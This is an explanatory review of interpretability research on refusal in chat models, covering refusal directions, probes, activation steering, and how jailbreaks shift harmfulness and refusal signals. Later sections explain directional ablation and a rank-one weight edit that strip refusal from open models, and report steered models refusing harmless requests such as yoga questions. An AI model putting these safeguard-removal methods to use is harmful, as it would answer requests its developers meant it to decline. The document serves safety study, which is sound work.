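# The Geometry of Refusal and Compliance in Language Model Activations

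## What a switch and a graded direction would each look like

A chat model is a language model trained to answer requests in conversation and to decline some of them. A typical model responds with a list when asked what yoga does for the body, but apologises and stops when asked how to break into a locked building. Researchers call answering compliance and declining refusal. The simplest way to study them is from the outside, by sending many requests and counting each kind of reply. This shows which requests the model refuses, but not how close it came to answering or whether slightly different wording would have changed the outcome.

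A language model computes its reply through a long series of arithmetic steps. Anyone who has the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, can record and alter the intermediate results. Developers of open-weight models publish these numbers but the makers of the strongest commercial models do not, so nearly all the evidence about how refusal works internally comes from open models, most of them small. Researchers want to know what changes inside a model when it refuses instead of answering. The model may flip between two internal states, like a light switch. It may hold a quantity that varies smoothly, with refusal growing as the quantity increases. Or the quantity may vary smoothly while refusal is all-or-nothing, starting only when the quantity crosses a threshold.

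### From a request to the first word of an answer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (several thousand of them in a typical chat model), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta that many of these experiments use, has 32 layers. Each layer makes two additions to a token's vector. Its attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and its MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) works on each token alone. With x for the vector of one token:

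x after the layer = x before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Because layers add to the vector and never overwrite it, researchers call the running vector the residual stream. An activation is the value of that vector for one token at one layer. Anything a layer or an experimenter adds to the stream stays there through the later layers unless one of them adds the opposite. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Some experimenters draw the token at random according to the probabilities, while others use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

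Before a chat model receives a request, software wraps it in a template, a fixed set of special tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the model's turn begins. Attention lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so only the template tokens after the request can hold information about it. These tokens are the same for every request, but their activations differ from one request to the next, and the model uses the activations at the last one to predict the first token of its reply.

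There is decent evidence that the decision to refuse or comply depends on the trailing template tokens. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, ran six open chat models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on harmful requests and swapped in activations recorded on harmless ones. Swaps at the trailing template tokens raised the probability of compliance more than swaps inside the request itself. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports that deleting the trailing tokens makes a model refuse far fewer harmful requests. This is weaker evidence than the swaps, because deletion also gives the model a format that was absent from its training, which could disrupt its behavior for other reasons.

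An experimenter can estimate how likely a model is to refuse from the probabilities of the reply's first token, without generating any text. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) noticed that each model's refusals begin with a few stock phrases, such as "I cannot". They summed the probabilities of the tokens that begin those phrases to get a refusal probability, P, and then took its log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)). Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance of refusal, 4 means a probability of about 0.98, and −4 means about 0.02. Log-odds make it easier to distinguish cases where the probabilities are all close to 0 or all close to 1.

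The shortcut has two weaknesses. First, the opening word may not match the rest of the answer. In one reply printed by Arditi and colleagues, an altered Qwen 72B model opens with a refusal and then supplies an outline of what the user wanted. Second, newer reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they reply. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) found that in four open reasoning models, whether the model refuses often depends on which chain of thought it happens to write, so no single position before the text begins can determine the outcome.

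### Concepts as directions

An activation of several thousand numbers is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, where lengths and angles work as they do in two dimensions. A direction is an arrow, or vector, of length one. The projection of an activation onto a direction measures how far the activation extends along it, and is computed by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. Cosine similarity is the projection divided by the activation's length, a number between −1 and 1 that depends only on the angle. In two dimensions, with the horizontal axis as the direction, the point (2.6, 0.5) has a projection of 2.6 and a cosine similarity of 0.98. Doubling the point to (5.2, 1.0) doubles the projection but doesn't change the cosine similarity. Papers on refusal sometimes report one measure and sometimes the other, and the two can change by different amounts.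 A subspace is the set of points that a group of directions can reach by scaling and adding, such as a line for one direction or a plane for two that are not parallel.

The usual reason for expecting a line in this space to have anything to do with refusing is the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its current wording to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues: "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." A feature here is any concept or property of the input, such as its language or sentiment. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the image of a mixing desk, on which each input sets thousands of sliders and each slider's position is the projection onto one direction.

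The hypothesis is false as a claim about all features. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, and numbers in addition problems, which lie along a spiral. A weaker claim about some features is hard to refute, because a failure for one concept in one model doesn't rule out other cases. They therefore insist that each claim specify the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the set of inputs. An experiment on a small network trained on records of the board game Othello shows why the definition matters. A linear readout of whether a square held a black or a white piece was right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, but accuracy rose to 99 per cent when the pieces were labelled "mine" or "yours" instead. The definition of "refusal" matters too, because the harmfulness of a request and the model's readiness to decline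 it usually go together, so a direction that tracks one will also appear to track the other.

The hypothesis also combines separate claims, including that a linear readout can measure a concept and that adding a vector can change it. The first can be true without the second. Lee and colleagues point out that the theorems connecting the two cover only a model's last layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues took their refusal directions from much earlier layers, roughly a quarter to three quarters of the way through the model. Researchers therefore need to test in each model whether a direction that measures refusal also controls it.

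### Three formulas and a worked example

The standard recipe for finding a refusal direction needs only two piles of requests. The experimenter runs the model on harmful requests and on harmless ones, records the activation at a chosen layer and token, averages within each pile, and subtracts. The result is the difference-in-means vector:

r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

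Dividing r by its length gives a direction of length one, r̂. Each layer and each trailing template token yields its own r, so the experimenter must choose among them. Arditi and colleagues chose by testing how well each candidate controlled refusal.

Activation steering adds a multiple of this vector while the model runs:

x′ = x + s·r

The number s is the strength, and a negative s pushes the other way. Directional ablation subtracts exactly as much of the direction as the activation contains:

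x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂

where r̂·x is the projection. Arditi and colleagues steered at a single layer and ablated at every layer, in both cases at all token positions. Ablation needs the wider reach because a later layer could otherwise write the direction back into the stream.

A two-dimensional example shows how the formulas behave. Suppose harmful requests have the mean activation (3, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1). Their difference is r = (2, 0), which has length 2, so r̂ = (1, 0). The second coordinate of r is 0 because both means have the same second coordinate. Steering the harmless mean with s = 1 gives (1, 1) + (2, 0) = (3, 1), which is the harmful mean. If a harmful request has the activation (2.6, 0.5), its projection onto r̂ is 2.6, and ablation changes the activation to (0, 0.5).

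A typical harmless request sits at 1 on the horizontal axis, and ablation has moved the harmful one past that point, to 0. Ablation moves harmless requests to 0 as well, so later layers cannot use the axis to tell requests apart. This is different from making a harmful request resemble a harmless one. Steering with s = −1 would have moved the point to (0.6, 0.5) and preserved the differences between requests. Arditi and colleagues found that ablation suppressed refusal in 13 open chat models. This shows that refusal depended on the axis, but not how refusal varies along it, because ablation tests only one value.

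### Three hypotheses

The dimmer hypothesis holds that both the internal quantity and the behaviour are graded. Each step along the direction increases refusal by about the same amount. Moderately harmful requests should have intermediate projections, and the model should either refuse them in some samples and answer in others, or give partial answers with warnings.

On the thermostat hypothesis the direction is just as smooth, but behaviour changes quickly over a short stretch of it. A straight line in log-odds is enough to produce this. Continue the example, and suppose that the later layers compute the log-odds of refusal as 4 times the horizontal coordinate, minus 8. They equal zero at 2, halfway between the two means. Start from the harmless mean and let each unit of strength add a quarter of r, which is (0.5, 0). The log-odds are then −4 + 2s:

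| Strength s | Activation | Log-odds | Refusal probability, thermostat | Refusal probability, dimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.0, 1) | −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | (1.5, 1) | −2 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 2 | (2.0, 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | (2.5, 1) | 2 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 4 | (3.0, 1) | 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The first unit of push raises the thermostat's probability by 0.10 and the second by 0.38, although nothing inside the model changes abruptly. With a steeper line, −40 + 20s, the probability would rise from 0.12 to 0.88 between s = 1.9 and s = 2.1, and an experimenter testing only whole-number strengths would see a switch. Under the same rule, the harmful request at (2.6, 0.5) has a refusal probability of 0.92, and ablation cuts it to about 0.0003.

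Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues derive this form from the linear representation hypothesis in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2026). If a weighted sum of the activation's entries determines the log-odds of a concept, then adding a multiple of the concept's direction shifts those log-odds in proportion to that multiple, whatever the input. The prediction fits their results well over a middle range of strengths but fails at large ones. They tested personas that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two models of similar size can adopt, not refusal. A sudden onset can also occur when the response is not linear. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) reports that a push on one neuron of Qwen2.5-3B broke no refusals below a critical size, and attributes the onset to curvature in the model's response.

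Under the switch hypothesis, refusal and compliance occupy separate stable regions, and the model's layers pull activations toward one or the other. These regions are usually called basins, by analogy with a valley that collects water from all sides. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) propose this account in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* and describe a pair of such basins in Llama 3 8B Instruct.

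As an invented example of pulling, let u be the signed horizontal distance from the boundary at 2, and let every layer replace u with u + ½u(1 − u²). The two means, at u = 1 and u = −1, stay where they are. The request at 2.6 moves to 2.79, then 2.94, then 2.99. A neighbour starting at 2.8 reaches 3.00 after the same three layers, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.2 to about 0.005. Points on opposite sides of the boundary move apart. Those starting at 2.1 and 1.9 end up at 2.33 and 1.67, so their gap grows from 0.2 to 0.66. Under the thermostat hypothesis, a small disturbance keeps roughly its original size through the layers, wherever it occurs.

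A plot of refusal probability hardly distinguishes a switch from a graded direction, because both give an S-shaped curve. The log-odds of refusal should show the difference more clearly. With a switch, they should level off deep inside a basin, where a further push changes almost nothing, while with a graded direction they keep rising in a straight line. Probabilities of 0.98 and 0.9997 look the same on most charts but are about 4 units apart in log-odds. The more direct test is to disturb activations slightly and measure whether the disturbance grows or shrinks over the following layers.

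Common experimental choices can also make one hypothesis look like another. Greedy decoding turns a smooth curve into a step, because the model refuses whenever the refusing token is the most probable, whether its probability is 0.51 or 0.99. Averaging over requests can make abrupt changes look gradual. If ten requests each flip abruptly, the first at strength 0.4, the second at 0.8 and so on up to 4.0, the overall refusal rate rises in even steps. The choice of requests matters too. Arditi and colleagues removed harmful requests that the model leaned toward answering and harmless ones that it leaned toward refusing. This makes sense for finding a direction, but the filter may account for part of any gap between the two groups in such data.

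If a model keeps refusing after steering stops, that alone does not show that refusal works like a switch. A brief push can cause a lasting change in a physical system with two stable states, so an experimenter might look for the same effect by steering the model for a single token. The refusal may well continue, but by then the model has written "I cannot" and processes those words at every later step. Information from earlier passes through the layers reaches later ones only through the text and what the model has stored about it. To attribute the persistence to a stable state in the activations, the experimenter would have to hold the words fixed and vary only the activations.

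### What a stable refusal region would require

Developers want harmful requests to put the model in a state that is hard to move it out of. People who call safety training robust or shallow often have such a state in mind but don't define it. At least four separate properties are involved, and a model can have some without the others.

The first is distance from the boundary. In the example, the request at 2.6 is 0.6 away and the harmful mean is 1.0 away. These distances are meaningful only in comparison with the disturbances the model meets in use, such as the shift that comes from rephrasing a request. The direction of a disturbance matters as well as its size. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a randomly chosen direction has a typical cosine similarity of about 1/64 with any given one, so random noise of length 1 moves an activation only about 0.016 along r. A model's response can therefore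 stay the same under a lot of random noise but change after a modest push along r.

An activation's distance from the boundary between refusal and compliance does not determine whether it recovers from small disturbances. An activation can be far from the boundary but have nothing pulling it back, so that successive pushes add up. It can also lie in a basin so narrow that one ordinary push carries it out. Only the switch hypothesis implies recovery, while under the thermostat hypothesis an activation is protected only by its distance from the boundary.

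The refusal region also has to cover harmful requests across topics, languages and styles of wording, and an average can hide failures to do so. For example, 90 harmful requests at 3.2 and 10 at 1.2 have a mean of 3. Those 10 lie well inside the compliance side, and the model answers them, no matter how deep and self-correcting the region is for the other 90.

Lastly, the region must exclude harmless requests. Otherwise a model could easily meet the other three conditions by refusing everything, which would give it perfect coverage and no nearby boundary. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tracks, for several directions, the refusal rate on harmful requests and the over-refusal rate, which is how often the model declines harmless ones. Both rates rise with steering strength, steeply for directions tied to safety and content policy and more gradually for those tied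 to requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. At high strength the directions become nearly indistinguishable. The gap between the two rates measures how selective a direction is. Without the over-refusal rate, readers can't tell whether steering has made the model more careful about harm or just less willing to answer.

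## Reading activations: where harmful and harmless requests lie

The least intrusive way to study refusal is to run a model on many requests, record the activations and look for patterns in them. The experimenter changes nothing, so these are the activations the model would produce in ordinary use. If harmful requests occupy one part of the space and harmless requests another, a simple formula called a linear probe can separate them. It multiplies each entry of an activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a cut-off. Projection onto the difference-in-means direction is the simplest version, because its weights are just the differences between the average harmful and average harmless activations.

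A probe's accuracy means little unless it is measured on requests that were not used to fit its weights. A probe with several thousand weights can perfectly separate almost any 200 activations, even if their labels are random.

### An early reading of harmfulness

Several later studies build on *Representation Engineering* (2023), which set out a general method for reading a concept from a model's activations. The experimenter collects pairs of prompts that differ in the concept, records an activation for each prompt, usually at the last token, and subtracts one activation in each pair from the other. Principal component analysis then finds the single direction along which these differences vary most. A new prompt's score is the projection of its activation onto that direction. Between 5 and 128 examples were usually enough, and the method worked for concepts as different as truthfulness,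 probability and happiness.

To find a direction for harmfulness, the researchers used Vicuna-13B, an early open chat model, with 64 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, and 64 ordinary ones from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The direction classified more than 90 per cent of new instructions correctly. The researchers then tried two attacks, a short fixed phrase and a string of machine-generated gibberish. Vicuna refused 99 per cent of harmful instructions without an attack, 65 per cent with the phrase and 16 per cent with the gibberish. Under both attacks, the direction still classified more than 90 per cent of instructions correctly. If the attacks had worked by making harmful requests look harmless inside the model, this accuracy should have dropped.

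The result covers one model and two attacks, and the two sources of prompts differ in style as well as in harmfulness. But the result raised the possibility that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

### Two signals at neighbouring tokens

Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two kinds of request could track either harmfulness or refusal. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Jiachen Zhao, Jing Huang and colleagues addressed this by collecting harmful requests that a model answered without any attack, and harmless requests that it refused. They used chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

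At each layer they located the centres of the two ordinary groups, refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, and measured which centre each exception lay closer to. They did this at the last token of the user's request and again at the last token of the template that follows it. The exceptions changed sides between the two positions:

| Type of exception | At the last token of the request | At the last template token |
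|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

At the end of the request, activations group by harmfulness, and a few tokens later they group by whether the model is about to refuse or comply. Zhao and colleagues also checked the other template tokens and the tokens just before the end of the request, but only activations at the last token of the request grouped both kinds of exception by harmfulness in every model. The researchers took a harmfulness direction from that token and a refusal direction from the last template token. In Llama 2, the two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, or an angle of about 84 degrees.

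The researchers raise another possible explanation for these groupings. The template token might also encode harmfulness, but incorrectly in the exceptional cases, so that the model answers a harmful request because it has misjudged the request as harmless. Steering didn't at first show which explanation was right, because adding either direction to harmless requests made the models refuse them.

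They therefore needed a task in which the model would use opposite words to recognise harm and to refuse. After each request, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. For a harmless request about baking a cake, the models answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The second result is weak evidence by itself, because a push toward words of refusal would keep the answer at "No" whatever other effects it had.

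Harmful requests are a better test of whether the refusal direction carries harmfulness. When asked whether these requests were harmful, the models answered "Certainly", and subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No". Zhao and colleagues report that adding the refusal direction, which makes a model decline ordinary requests, also produced "No". If the refusal direction carried harmfulness, adding it should have strengthened "Certainly". This result fits a direction that mainly promotes negative replies.

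The gap between the two directions varies by layer. *HARC* (2026), which proposes a training method that ties them together, finds that they diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B and reports the same general structure in five model families.

### What successful attacks do to each signal

A jailbreak is a change to a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. If harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, a jailbreak could work by lowering either one. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts consistently lowered the refusal signal, while the harmfulness signal stayed high for some of them, most clearly those that rely on persuasion. When persuasion attacks succeeded on Qwen2, a classifier that used only the harmfulness signal still labelled 75 per cent of the prompts harmful, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model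 that Meta trained to detect unsafe text. The harmfulness signal also changed little when the researchers retrained models to accept harmful requests. But the classifier missed a quarter of the successful persuasion prompts, so some attacks probably lower both signals.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, put more weight on harmfulness. They applied 25 kinds of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests and measured the cosine similarity between the activations and a harmfulness direction. Successful jailbreaks lowered this similarity at the end of the instruction in Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B and Qwen1.5 14B, but much less in MPT 7B. The size of the drop did not predict how well an attack worked. Asking for a poem was among the attacks that lowered the similarity most, but it succeeded on only a third of requests to Vicuna 13B. One attack that gave Qwen1.5 14B a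 persona lowered the similarity rather little and succeeded about 96 per cent of the time.

In the extended 2026 version of the study, Ball and colleagues also changed the activations to estimate how much of a jailbreak's effect depends on the harmfulness signal. They computed the average shift that each kind of jailbreak causes in the activations, then subtracted it while the model processed successful jailbreaks, including ones of other kinds. In Vicuna 13B, only 2 per cent of the attacks still worked after this subtraction. When they first removed the harmfulness component from the shifts, 48 per cent still worked, and when they subtracted a random vector of the same length instead, 66 per cent did. In MPT 7B, removing the harmfulness component made almost no difference (5 per cent against 7). Lowering the harmfulness signal thus seems to be a large part of how jailbreaks work in some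 models and a small part in others.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they took their "harmfulness" directions from different positions in the prompt. Ball and colleagues used the tag that closes the user's instruction. That tag is part of the template, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by whether the model refuses. Some of the drop in "harmfulness" may therefore be a drop in refusal. Ball and colleagues anticipated this problem and repeated the measurement with a direction averaged over all the instruction's tokens. The drop was smaller in every model except MPT 7B, but it did not disappear.

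Their use of cosine similarity may also exaggerate the effect. A jailbreak adds material to the prompt, such as a persona or a story, which adds other components to the activation. In the earlier two-dimensional example, moving a request from (2.6, 0.5) to (2.6, 2.6) cuts its cosine similarity with the horizontal axis from 0.98 to 0.71, although its projection is still 2.6. Ball and colleagues also averaged only over successful attacks, so their figures can't show whether failed attacks of the same kind lower the signal just as much.

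When an attacker writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there, the harmfulness reading on the request cannot change. Attention only draws on earlier tokens, so the request's activations are identical with and without the attack. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) confirmed that the reading was already strong. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a probe gave an average score of 0.975 to harmful requests that the model answered under attack, 0.966 to harmful requests that it refused without the attack, and 0.055 to harmless requests.

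A weakened version of the attack is more informative. Under it, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29, and the probe's score helped predict which ones it refused. In a randomly chosen pair of one refused and one answered request, the refused one had the higher score 63 to 72 per cent of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Prompt length and the number of alarming words did not predict refusal. Kwon calls this moderate evidence, given the small sample. The result is consistent with a graded harm signal that contributes to refusal but does not fully determine it.

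Two other studies report a readable harm signal in settings where refusal fails. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that harmfulness stays easier to read than refusal in attacks spread over several turns of conversation. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports the same pattern for languages that are scarce in training data.

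### Whether two regions are enough

All three hypotheses from the previous section place refused requests on one side of a boundary and answered requests on the other. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, argue that this apparent separation came from small samples. Earlier studies, many with about 100 prompts of each type, disagreed about whether jailbreaks move activations from the harmful region to the harmless one gradually, layer by layer, or abruptly in the deeper layers. When Gao and colleagues repeated some of these analyses with more prompts, the results changed. In one analysis with 100 prompts of each type, a straight line separated the harmful and harmless groups, and most jailbreak prompts fell on the harmless side. With thousands of prompts, the line no longer separated the groups cleanly, and half of the jailbreak prompts grouped with the harmful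 ones.

They ran their own dataset of 32,507 prompts, including seven kinds of jailbreak, through Vicuna-7B. In most layers, harmful and harmless activations overlapped, while jailbreak activations formed separate regions. Fewer than 40 per cent of the jailbreak activations lay inside the region of plain harmful requests. The jailbreak activations began to shift in the lowest layers and shifted most in the low and middle ones. The researchers concluded that harmful requests lie inside a closed "safety boundary", and that a jailbreak works by leaving this region in any direction rather than by crossing to the harmless side.

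The overlap is weaker evidence against the probe results than it seems. Gao and colleagues judged it from flat maps made with multidimensional scaling, which places points so that the distances between them match the original distances as closely as possible. Two groups can overlap on such a map and still be easy to separate in the full space. If harmful and harmless requests differ mainly along one direction, while topic, length and format spread them out along hundreds of others, the map will mostly reflect those other differences. A probe with thousands of weights could still find that one direction. The separate jailbreak regions are harder to dismiss, because groups that are far apart on the map were probably far apart in the full space too.

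To test whether the boundary is closed, Gao and colleagues shifted the activations of harmful requests in random directions. Resistance to harmful requests started above 99 per cent, fell slowly as the shifts grew, and then dropped sharply over a narrow range of distances. A closed region would produce this result, but general damage might too, since a large enough random shift will disturb everything the later layers compute, including whatever produces a refusal. The defence they built on the idea of a closed boundary gives that idea some further support. It pulls extreme activation values back toward the usual range, and it blocked more than 98 per cent of attacks on average while reducing the model's general ability by less than 2 per cent.

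Other measurements also put attack prompts outside the groups of ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. In the 2024 version of their study, Ball and colleagues plotted the shift in activations that each jailbreak causes. The shifts formed a separate cluster for each kind of jailbreak, even one that adds different gibberish to every request. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) compared prompts by their cosine similarities with the refusal direction at several layers and tokens. On Llama-3-8B, one class of attack prompts lay a median distance of 7.1 from the nearer of the harmful and harmless clusters, in units that allow for the cluster's spread, compared with 2.7 for both harmful and harmless prompts.

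Plain harmful requests do not form a single compact group either. Maruyama and Pace computed separate directions for seven categories of harm in Olmo 3 7B. The directions for violence, drugs, financial crime and other non-violent crime were similar. The direction for privacy violations was quite different from these, and those for hate speech and discrimination fell in between. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary by category, while refusal directions are more consistent. This suggests that several harm signals feed into a shared refusal signal.

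Prompts therefore lie in more than two regions, but the model may still have only two states of behaviour. An activation can be far from those of all ordinary harmless requests and still have a low projection onto the refusal direction. If later layers use only that projection, the model will answer. We therefore can't determine how many distinct outcomes the later layers produce, or whether the change from one to another is gradual, by counting clusters of prompts.

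### Topic and wording

Harmful and harmless test sets usually come from different authors with different habits, and a probe can rely on any consistent difference between them. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last layer of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was above 98 per cent on new prompts from the same datasets but fell sharply on harmful prompts from other datasets. One probe on Llama 3.1 70B went from 99.4 per cent to 0.5 per cent on one new dataset and 0.4 per cent on another. Random guessing would have scored about 50 per cent, so the probe must have relied on a consistent cue that indicated the wrong label in the new data.

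A classifier that only counted words and short phrases, without access to the model, scored 84 to 100 per cent on the original datasets. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the prompts' harmful content with something innocent while keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a weapon might become one about making bread. The probes classified only 8 to 37 per cent of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased the innocent prompts, the figure rose to 83 to 100 per cent. The probes had mostly learned the phrasing of prompts in harmful datasets.

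Olmo 3 allows an even simpler check because its earliest available version has had essentially no training, and so has no notion of harm. When Maruyama and Pace tested their directions on prompts from the same sources, harmful and harmless prompts still separated almost perfectly in this version, because the vocabulary alone was enough to distinguish them. The untrained network did little better than chance at separating harmful prompts from innocent rewrites with the same structure, but this separation improved over training roughly as one would expect of a learned concept.

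These results discredit many high accuracy figures, perhaps including the one for Vicuna-13B, but they don't show that models lack a harm signal. Wang and colleagues trained their probes without any harmless prompts phrased like harmful ones, so the training data didn't penalize relying on phrasing. Better data can reduce the problem. For instance, Ball and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with most of the same words, and the resulting direction still induced refusal when they added it to harmless questions.

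Kwon tested a probe on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a computer process. On Qwen2.5-1.5B the probe flagged 12 per cent of the harmless ones, whereas the probes of Wang and colleagues flagged 40 to 80 per cent. But it also gave the harmful prompts in the set an average score of only 0.49, compared with 0.97 for harmful prompts phrased like its training data. Training it on a wider mix of harmful prompts raised its detection rate, but also raised its false alarm rate to 64 per cent.

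This objection applies only partly to Zhao and colleagues' comparison of two token positions. Each exceptional request has the same wording at both positions, so wording alone cannot explain why it falls in different groups at the two positions. Wording could still explain the grouping at the first position if the harmful requests that a model answers are phrased like the ones it refuses. The experiment with the question about harm is stronger evidence here because the direction changed the model's answers.

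### A readable signal and a used one

Even a probe that passes every test of wording shows only that an activation contains certain information, which later layers may ignore. *Representation Engineering* states that reading activations gives only correlational evidence, and lists three further kinds of experiment: stimulating or suppressing the activity to see whether it has an effect, removing it to see whether the behaviour depends on it, and restoring it after removal to see whether it is sufficient for the behaviour.

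Researchers can also start from a direction known to affect refusal and look for earlier signals that raise or lower the projection onto it. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* does this in Gemma-2-2b, a small chat model from Google. It takes a refusal direction at layer 15 and computes the gradient of the projection onto that direction with respect to the activations at layer 5. The gradient measures how much the projection would change for a small change in each entry of the layer 5 activations. To interpret the gradient, the paper uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation down into a small number of features from a large dictionary. Researchers can often label these features by looking at the texts that activate them.

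They chose three harmless prompts that seemed close to the border of refusal, all of which the model answered. One asked for a strategy for hugging a person, another asked how to test the effect of a new bacterium in a laboratory, and the third asked how to get a client to pay for a service. For the hugging prompt, the features with the strongest upward influence on the refusal direction concerned sexual content, sexual violence and domination. For the laboratory prompt, they included death and infectious disease, and for the payment prompt, they included danger and scams. Adding one of these features at layer 5 was often enough to make the model refuse, and the refusal matched the feature's topic. For example, when the scam feature was added, the model declined to explain how to scam people.

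Other features lowered the projection onto the refusal direction. For the hugging prompt, these included features for social gestures, farewells and greetings, which all suggest that the request is innocent. Randomly chosen features affected the projection less than the top features did. So the refusal direction in this model seems to combine many cues about a request's subject and setting, both for and against refusal.

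This small study used handwritten prompts, an arbitrarily chosen layer (layer 5) and one model of about 2 billion parameters. The themed refusals are also weaker evidence than the gradients, because a model that has begun to refuse may generate a reason that fits the topic afterwards. But if the finding holds more widely, the model's own refusal direction responds to topic, as trained probes can. A harmless request about bacteria or payments could then lie closer to refusal just because of its topic.

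## Erasing or adding a single direction

Arditi and colleagues changed each model's activations along a single direction, which was enough to suppress refusal or to cause it.

### One vector for each of 13 models

The 13 open chat models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through each model and computed a difference-in-means vector at every layer for each template token after the request. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, so it had 160 candidate vectors.

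Arditi and colleagues tested each candidate direction on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They chose the one whose ablation most reduced the log-odds of refusal on harmful requests, subject to three conditions. Adding the direction to harmless requests had to raise their average log-odds of refusal above zero, and ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless requests almost unchanged. The direction also could not come from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction may do little more than promote the opening word of a refusal. Every chosen direction had therefore already induced refusal on a small scale before the main tests. Those tests used new requests, so the results are not circular, but the directions were selected for these properties. The researchers call their work "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how best to find such a direction.

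The main tests used 100 harmful requests in ten categories and 100 harmless ones. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and a separate model, Llama Guard 2, classified its content as safe or unsafe. The unaltered models refused nearly all the harmful requests. In Llama 3 8B, ablation cut the share of replies with a refusal phrase from 95 to 1 per cent, and the share classified as safe from 97 to 15 per cent. A reply can be safe without being a refusal. When asked to prove that the Earth is flat, the altered Llama 3 70B explained why it is round. When asked for a bomb tutorial, the altered Gemma 7B gave roughly a recipe for a bath bomb.

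Adding the vector at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous, and it refused to list verbs in the present continuous on the grounds that doing so would be "illegal and unethical".

The size of this effect varied a lot between models. On the 32 harmless requests used for selection, adding the vector brought the average log-odds of refusal to 7.7 in Llama 3 8B and 6.9 in Gemma 7B, but only to 1.1 in Qwen 7B and 0.1 in Llama 3 70B, which is close to an even chance. Most of this variation doesn't show up in the refusal rates, because Arditi and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout.

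Subtracting the vector at one layer removed refusal about as well as ablation did, but damaged ordinary answers more. Cross-entropy loss, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well, is one measure of this damage. On replies that Llama 3 8B had written to harmless requests, the loss rose from 0.195 to 0.213 under ablation and to 0.441 under subtraction. Subtraction moves every activation by the same amount, so it pushes the activations for harmless requests far outside their usual range, while ablation only sets their component along the vector to zero.

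The altered models could still produce the words of a refusal. When asked to repeat a sentence beginning "I cannot provide instructions", the altered Llama 3 8B did so. It also kept some ability to identify what a chat model should refuse, even though it no longer refused such requests itself. Given five requests and asked which ones it should reject, it picked the same three as the original model, though the reasons it gave made little sense.

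### The same change made in the weights

Ablation as described so far takes place while the model runs, with the experimenter altering each activation as it appears. Arditi and colleagues proved that a permanent change to the weights does exactly the same thing. Everything in the residual stream comes from the matrices that turn tokens into their first vectors and from the output matrices of the attention and MLP parts. If W is one of these matrices and t is its input, the matrix adds Wt to the stream. The edit replaces W with

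W′ = W − r̂(r̂ᵀW)

where r̂ᵀW is a row of numbers, the projections of W's columns onto r̂. The matrix now adds Wt − r̂(r̂·Wt), which is the ablation formula applied to Wt. If no contribution to the stream has a component along r̂, their sum has none either, and there is nothing left to ablate. Every column of the subtracted matrix is a multiple of r̂, which is what mathematicians mean by a rank-one matrix.

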